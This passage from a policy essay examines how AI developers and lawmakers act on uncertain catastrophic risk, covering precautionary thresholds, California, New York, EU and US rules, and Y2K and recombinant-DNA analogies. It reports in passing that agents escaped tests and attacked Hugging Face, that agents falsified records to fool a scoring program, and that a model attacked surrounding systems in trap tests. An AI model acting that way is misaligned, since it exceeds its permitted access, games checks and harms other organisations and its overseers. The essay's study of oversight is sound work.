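More tests resolved the doubt in 25 days. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In addition, it took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. On September 1, OpenAI declared the model Critical.

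This is the only one of the three decisions in which later tests confirmed the danger. Waiting for proof would have left a Critical model under weaker controls for those 25 days.

Other results were more reassuring. OpenAI set traps to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may have recognised the traps, but the result is some evidence that its greater ability had not made it more likely to misbehave.

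Users bore part of the burden after the release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the release because of concerns about hacking. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity features first, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

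Anthropic and OpenAI followed roughly the same rule in all three cases. If they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, they protected it as though it had. Under this version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty justifies action and the developer bears part of the burden of proof. This is much less demanding than requiring proof of safety, because the company can still release the model once the safeguards are in place.

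A rule like this should produce false alarms. If a developer acts whenever a model has at least a 10% chance of being over the threshold, about nine in ten of the models that only just trigger the rule will turn out to be under the threshold. A developer whose alarms all proved correct would probably be waiting too long to act. The decision on Opus 4 could therefore have been right even if the model was under the threshold.

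The rule protects people only if the threshold is set sensibly. Ho and Berg could not find out where Anthropic's limits for its weapons-planning trial had come from. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic could hardly have ruled out that its models met the old one.

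Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it worries about. That may be true, and Anthropic still blocks a lot of professional biology work on Fable 5. But a developer that can change the threshold can end its own uncertainty without learning anything about the model.

The rule also ignores how likely the model is to be over the threshold. Suppose a model over the threshold would cause $1 billion of expected harm if released unprotected. A filter that halves the harm and costs $25 million is worth having if the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 5%. Holding the model back would prevent all the harm, but if it cost $800 million, it would be better than an unprotected release only if that chance were above 80%. A developer could say it "cannot rule out" the danger at either probability.

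The lack of evidence hardly matters when a safeguard takes little effort. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case about the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which took little more than staff time.

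In biology, the same reasoning now burdens legitimate scientists much more than it once did. The 2025 filters aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic now says it can no longer rule out that its models would help sophisticated users too. Because those users' requests look much like ordinary research, guarding against a few skilled attackers also restricts many legitimate scientists. A temporary restriction is easier to defend, as when biologists paused some recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, but Anthropic's doubt may last for years if nobody can devise a test to resolve it.

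Finally, the developer itself judges whether it can rule out a danger. A company is more likely to notice that it can't if it runs many demanding tests than if it runs none. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic had reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested for such risks. Those four companies were the least able to rule out a danger, so the rule should have restricted them the most, but nobody was in a position to apply it to them.

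Even a conscientious company has to decide how much danger the public should accept and how much useful work to block. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test its model Astra. Their results could show that the company was too confident or too worried about what the model can do, but OpenAI would still decide how much doubt was enough to act on.

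## How lawmakers have justified rules without a disaster to point to

Elected lawmakers have a better claim than a company to make such value judgements, but they have to defend them in public. Since 2024, officials in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have had to decide how to regulate frontier AI before it had caused a catastrophe. Few said they would wait for one, but they disagreed about what else counts as evidence and how much of it each kind of rule needs.

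### Newsom's veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

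In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not sign a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define this phrase, but it sounds like a forecast based on how quickly models are improving, which somebody could produce before any disaster. He also contrasted the bill with others he had signed on "specific, known risks". The risk of a chatbot-assisted pandemic could meet the first standard, because tests can show models getting better at virology. If "known" means that the harm has already happened, that risk could meet the second standard only after such a pandemic.

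Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a California State Senate press release that the governor was faulting it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's point about settings makes sense for a system that screens job applicants. It makes less sense for catastrophic failures, since a novice could get weapons advice from an ordinary chatbot, and OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face during a test.

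### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Others, like Newsom, wanted rules to be based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" rules.

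In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring evidence of harm before regulating can delay the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies decide what outsiders learn. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because a company can lose a lawsuit over an internal email.

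A clean record can also hide a high risk of failure. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine successes do not rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for decades. They also point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies, including AI companies. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's reasoning carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

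Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food producers. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition label requirements do for food producers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules would improve the understanding. They list 15 process measures, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

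One objection to reporting rules is that they lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Their answer is mostly convincing, though a reporting rule may also create an agency whose staff have their own reasons to want more power.

The two sides have since moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani and 19 co-authors, *Science*, 2025) argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help generate evidence. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a stricter rule needs.

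The distinction between process and substance suggests a rough ranking of rules by how much evidence they need. To require disclosure, lawmakers need to show that a threat is plausible and that information about it is lacking. To require a safeguard, they also need evidence that the threat is real and that the safeguard reduces it enough to be worth its drawbacks. To ban or pause an activity, they need evidence that no milder rule would be enough, because the public loses all of the activity's benefits.

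Even disclosure rules need some justification, because a cheap rule is still a waste if it changes nothing. Suppose reporting rules cost $20 million a year and remove a thousandth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. They break even only if the chance of that loss is at least 1 in 50 a year. Most of their value would have to come from what lawmakers learn and then do about it.

### The California report

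When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the group's conclusions the following June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on particular bills, but they argued that evidence doesn't have to consist of observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They wanted policymakers to also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries.

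One comparison is with ExxonMobil, whose researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately decades ago while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. If independent experts had been able to check the company's models, governments might have acted sooner. Another comparison is with internet security. Academics warned in the 1970s that computer networks were insecure, and in 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of all internet-connected machines within a day. By then the weaknesses were part of the internet's design, and many were still there years later.

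These comparisons are less persuasive than they look, partly because the report draws its lessons from hazards that turned out to be real, in internet security, tobacco, fossil fuels, pesticides, building codes and seat belts. A fairer sample would include false alarms. Forecasts of an AI takeover also have no support comparable to the evidence on climate change and smoking. Climate scientists had well-tested physics to work from, and by 1954 a study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers.

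The report's evidence about AI itself is better. In the nine months after the veto, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported models at or near one of their own warning levels for dangerous abilities. That is close to the "trajectory analysis" Newsom had asked for, although it came from the companies' own tests. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the evidence for biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still inconclusive, so they recommended measures that would produce more evidence, including public disclosure, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

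### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he credited the experts with showing how to regulate "prudently and proactively". His office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) adds that the law fills a gap left by the federal government.

*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, begins with the legislature's reasons for the law. Lawmakers claimed only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but they said more definitely that some developers were not telling the public enough. Anyone could check this second claim by reading what the companies had published, so the case for the law rested largely on a present lack of information and needed no firm prediction of disaster.

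SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
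- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" lets the law cover events that have never happened. The definition also excludes information available in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, so it covers only some of the risk that AI adds.

Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable and does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety, calls the law a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

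Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only large models, yet SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This is less inconsistent than it seems, because a poor threshold does less harm in a process rule than in a rule that requires safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that a poor threshold in a process rule usually means that some company fills in unnecessary forms.

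### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a much stricter bill. The June 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) would have required large developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards" and barred them from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

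In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors justified acting early by citing expert warnings about AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. They also quoted the California report's view that the chance to set up good rules might not last. A limited opportunity is a reason to pass something soon, but it doesn't help lawmakers choose which rule to pass.

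Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had similarly objected that the attorney general would have enormous discretion over which risks counted as unreasonable. This is again the problem with qualitative standards, and a state that fines people for missing a standard needs to tell them what it is, even if a developer can set itself a vague one and decide when it has met it.

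The final text of New York's *RAISE Act*, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, drops the ban on deployment and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk. The maximum fine for repeat violations is now $3 million. New York went further than California by creating a dedicated office that can write new rules and by requiring developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

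The rewrite also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, which may be its most harmful change. The 2025 version covered both critical failures of a developer's controls and models acting on their own in ways no user had requested, as long as the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified under that definition.

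Under both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, a critical incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the agents that falsified records were trying to fool a scoring program, so OpenAI could argue that neither law would require it to report such an attack. These definitions leave out many near misses that could provide the evidence lawmakers wanted before a catastrophe.

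### Mistakes that last, and rules that favour large companies

Bommasani and colleagues used the internet's history to argue for early action, but a bad early rule can also last. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be an example, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, and a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

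An early rule can also be too weak. The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required only a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues note that weak federal rules blocked stronger state ones. The same could happen with AI. The law firm Pillsbury described a draft bill in Congress in June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If the federal rules were weaker than the state laws they replaced, people would lose protection and the government would collect less of the evidence it needs to improve the rules.

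Regulation can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A $5 million compliance department would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. But the state therefore learns less about smaller developers, even though the legislature admits they may pose catastrophic risks in future. Such an exemption would be more dangerous in a law that required safeguards, because attackers could switch to an exempt company's model.

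### Europe's mandatory safeguards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires more than disclosure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include reasonably foreseeable harms as well as actual ones. A 2025 code of practice describes how developers can comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

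Casper and colleagues found in February 2025 that the EU had fully adopted nine of their 15 evidence-seeking measures and partly adopted five more. The United States had fully adopted one, a government AI safety institute. The EU therefore chose both to gather evidence and to require safeguards.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The powers took effect within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but lawmakers had set the date two years earlier.

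The Commission's inquiries, by contrast, are a response to the incidents. By October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, Europe's rules, like California's and New York's, fail to cover much of what happens before release.

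### Washington's voluntary approach

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026, also before the break-outs. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), justifies the order mainly by the need to defend government systems and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. An order justified this way is easier to defend than a rule about pandemics, because cyberattacks are common.

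Under the order, agencies will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over fears that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice, since a company that refused could attract national security scrutiny.

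Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name.

On September 29, after the break-outs had become public, Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The incidents may have helped bring about the accord, but the timing alone doesn't show this. Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" two weeks before signing it, and in November he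 told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

### Whether stricter rules had stronger evidence

| Type of rule | What it needs | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | A plausible threat and a lack of information | California and New York adopted it |
| Mandatory safeguards | Also evidence that the threat is real and the safeguard is worth its drawbacks | Newsom vetoed them, Hochul had them removed and the EU adopted them |
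| Ban or pause | Also evidence that nothing milder would do | The US government forced two models off the market for 19 days |

California and New York fit the expected order well. Both had suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and both ended up with disclosure rules after dropping mandatory safeguards. But politics could explain this equally well, since weak rules may pass first because companies fight them less. The RAISE Act's sponsors say that technology lobbyists and investors spent millions trying to defeat or weaken it. Even SB 53 met resistance from industry groups such as TechNet, which opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

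The 2026 incidents gave lawmakers much better evidence that agents can escape and attack other companies. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle to stricter rules, those rules should have become easier to pass. The incidents are only a partial test of this, and it is too early to judge Congress or the states by it because legislation is slow. The White House could act quickly, and it chose voluntary audits while continuing to oppose strong regulation.

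The EU required safeguards on evidence that Newsom and Hochul had not thought sufficient for similar rules, because its lawmakers accepted foreseeable harm as grounds for more than disclosure. That choice looks better after the incidents than it did in 2024, at least for containment and monitoring. The incidents provide little evidence about whether bioweapon filters are necessary.

The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models departs furthest from the order, because it was the most restrictive of these measures and came before the break-outs. Legislators have to win votes and usually give public reasons, whereas officials with existing national security powers can act within days and keep their evidence secret. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The Commerce Department may have had good grounds for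 the withdrawal, but the public has had little chance to learn what they were or what changed by July 1.

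## Deciding whether to keep, change or drop a safeguard

Once a safeguard is in place, someone will eventually ask whether it is still needed. If it works, its defenders may have little evidence that it is, because it prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary. A more effective safeguard therefore looks more like a waste of money. This problem is often called the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists first used the term for something else.

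### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and fixing these programs. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

Critics of Y2K spending found their best evidence in countries and businesses that had done little to prepare. Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States or Britain and had no disasters either. An estimated 1.5 million American small businesses made no repairs, yet on the first working day of 2000 the Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly as many as on a normal day. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

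These comparisons are weaker than they look because the big spenders also protected the small ones. A shop that did nothing was probably running standard software that its supplier had already fixed. The big spenders also tended to have the most to lose. A large bank had millions of lines of its own code, while many Russian power stations still relied on manual controls.

Suppose software suppliers spent $100 billion on fixes that everyone received, and cautious countries spent another $200 billion looking for the remaining faults. Comparing cautious countries with relaxed ones could show that much of the $200 billion was wasted, but we couldn't use that comparison to judge the $100 billion, because no country went without those fixes.

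Engineers could test a computer more directly by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The repairs also missed some faults. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

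The danger was therefore real, though some of the spending was probably excessive. Waiting for a failure is reasonable for a payroll system, which staff can repair in a day, but not for a safeguard against a pandemic.

### How biologists relaxed their own rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Within two years, new techniques had made recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, much easier to produce.

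In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

The letter also called for an international meeting. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, seven months into the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger of each experiment, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous to do.

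The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities with airlocks, and separate levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle biological level, no more than 1 in 100 million of the bacteria was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The rules made some work very inconvenient. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its experiment with human insulin DNA to a high-security laboratory in England.

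Meanwhile, researchers tested whether the fears behind the rules were justified. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it died out in the gut within days. In 1977, infectious disease experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn this strain into one that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then ran the kind of experiment people had feared. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

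NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, when it allowed most experiments with the standard strain under the lowest level of containment. It kept stricter rules for genes for powerful toxins, which the reassuring experiments had not covered.

NIH could relax the rules partly because they were graded, so it could move one type of experiment down a level without deciding whether all genetic engineering was safe. It also had evidence from planned experiments, which was far more informative than the lack of accidents. By the rule of three, four years without a serious accident are consistent with a rate of up to three accidents every four years.

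NIH could also change the guidelines itself, after publishing its proposals, inviting comments and consulting an advisory committee that came to include members of the public. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none. If it had written the 1976 rules into law, scientists would probably have waited much longer for them to be relaxed. One flaw in the arrangement was that NIH also funded much of the research it regulated.

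AI developers would find it harder to repeat this success, because reassuring experimental results from one AI model may not apply to the next. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* was much the same in 1980 as in 1975, so evidence about it stayed relevant.

### A safeguard that nobody noticed was off

People can also keep believing a safeguard works after it has stopped, as Anthropic did with its bioweapon filters on the contractor platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and their logs. According to The Next Web, people on those platforms had about 133 million exchanges with the models during the eleven months while the filters were off.

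Although Anthropic raised its February risk rating after finding the gap, it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused harm, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The company's later search of the conversations should have covered more of the red-teaming transcripts. Staff read all 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming, but only 30 of the 378 from red-teaming exercises. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, and that job would have given the attacker a good excuse for asking about weapons. All 30 transcripts were harmless, but that result is consistent with up to about a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts being real misuse.

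Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, since its August report describes other safeguards that failed unnoticed. Mowshowitz notes that filters meant to keep certain misleading transcripts out of the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. The online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another case, in which AI agents were running without monitoring or permission checks on computers with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because one of the agents deleted many jobs.

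Biologists complain within hours when a filter blocks too much, but nobody complains when it blocks nothing, so that fault can last much longer. A developer can catch it sooner by sending a known dangerous request through every platform each day and raising an alarm if it gets an answer. The 133 million exchanges averaged about 400,000 a day, so a daily test would have exposed the gap before 1% of them had taken place. The test account would have had to be set up exactly like a contractor's, because a test on an ordinary customer's account would have passed every day.

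### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It also turned some other promises, including protection against theft by the most capable governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem in which a careful developer that paused alone would let careless ones set the pace. According to GovAI, a second reason was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

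NIH relaxed its rules because experiments had lowered its estimate of the risk. Anthropic instead relaxed its policy because it expected the old one to be too burdensome and achieve too little if competitors did not follow. This can be a good reason to drop a safeguard, but it needs evidence about competitors. Anthropic acted on a forecast, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

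The rewrite also shifted the burden of proof. An escape clause in the previous policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if it had evidence that a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, the company has to delay only if it has evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are being careful. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the policy now favours going ahead rather than stopping.

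Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. The company had called the old policy "a public commitment", and some people say they relied on it, for example when deciding where to work. Defenders point to the escape clause, and to the company's statements from the start that the policy would change. The clause shows that the promise was never absolute. But in their assessment, published by GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed this.

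Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred dropping it openly to keeping a promise that the company would not honour. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, including the protections it activated for Claude Opus 4. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting requirements, and thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

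The new reporting requirements have already been useful. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must describe any noteworthy lapse in the safeguards since the previous report. The August report disclosed the gap in the filters, which the public might never have learned about under the old policy. But Anthropic may still report a danger and go ahead without the "strong argument" for safety that it recommends.

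Mowshowitz accepts that developers must be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule. This is sensible because a promise to pause is meant for the moment when pausing would set the developer back, and it achieves little if that setback is itself a good enough reason to withdraw it.

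### Writing the review into the safeguard

A developer or regulator can avoid much of this trouble by deciding, when it adopts a safeguard, how it will later judge whether to keep it. Nobody yet knows then which answer will be convenient. The table uses made-up figures to show what a developer might write down for a bioweapon filter.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| What would end or loosen it | Two independent trials, each large enough to detect a 1.5-fold uplift, find none with the newest model |
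| What would tighten it | Red-teamers find a jailbreak that works on more than half of the essential questions |
| What does not count | A year without an attack |
| How to check that it is running | A daily test request on every platform, with an alarm if the model answers |
| When to review it | Every six months, and before each more capable model |
| Who decides | A panel that includes people the company cannot dismiss |
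| What happens if nobody decides | The filter stays on |

If safeguards expire unless someone proves they are still needed, the ones that work will tend to end because of the prevention paradox, but a safeguard that continues until someone proves it useless may last forever. Continuing is the safer default for a filter that deprives people of little. A pause or a ban deprives them of much more, so it makes sense to set an end date and require a fresh decision to extend it. The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium did something similar by asking for a meeting to decide what should follow.

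A developer can also loosen a safeguard in stages. It might allow toxicology questions from vetted laboratories first, study what they ask, and then decide whether to allow them from everyone else. Anthropic's retrained biology filter was partly a change of this kind, since it relaxed restrictions on some areas of biology but not others.

These conditions won't constrain a developer that can rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Its explanation, that rushed tests are worse, is plausible, but a company can nearly always find a plausible reason to relax a rule it has just failed to meet.

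Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. NIH invited comments before it decided. A developer could likewise invite comments on looser rules by publishing them, with the evidence for them, 90 days before they take effect. Stricter rules could take effect at once. The developer could also agree not to apply looser rules to any model it has already begun to test. An emergency might justify an exception, but the developer should then have to explain publicly what the emergency was.
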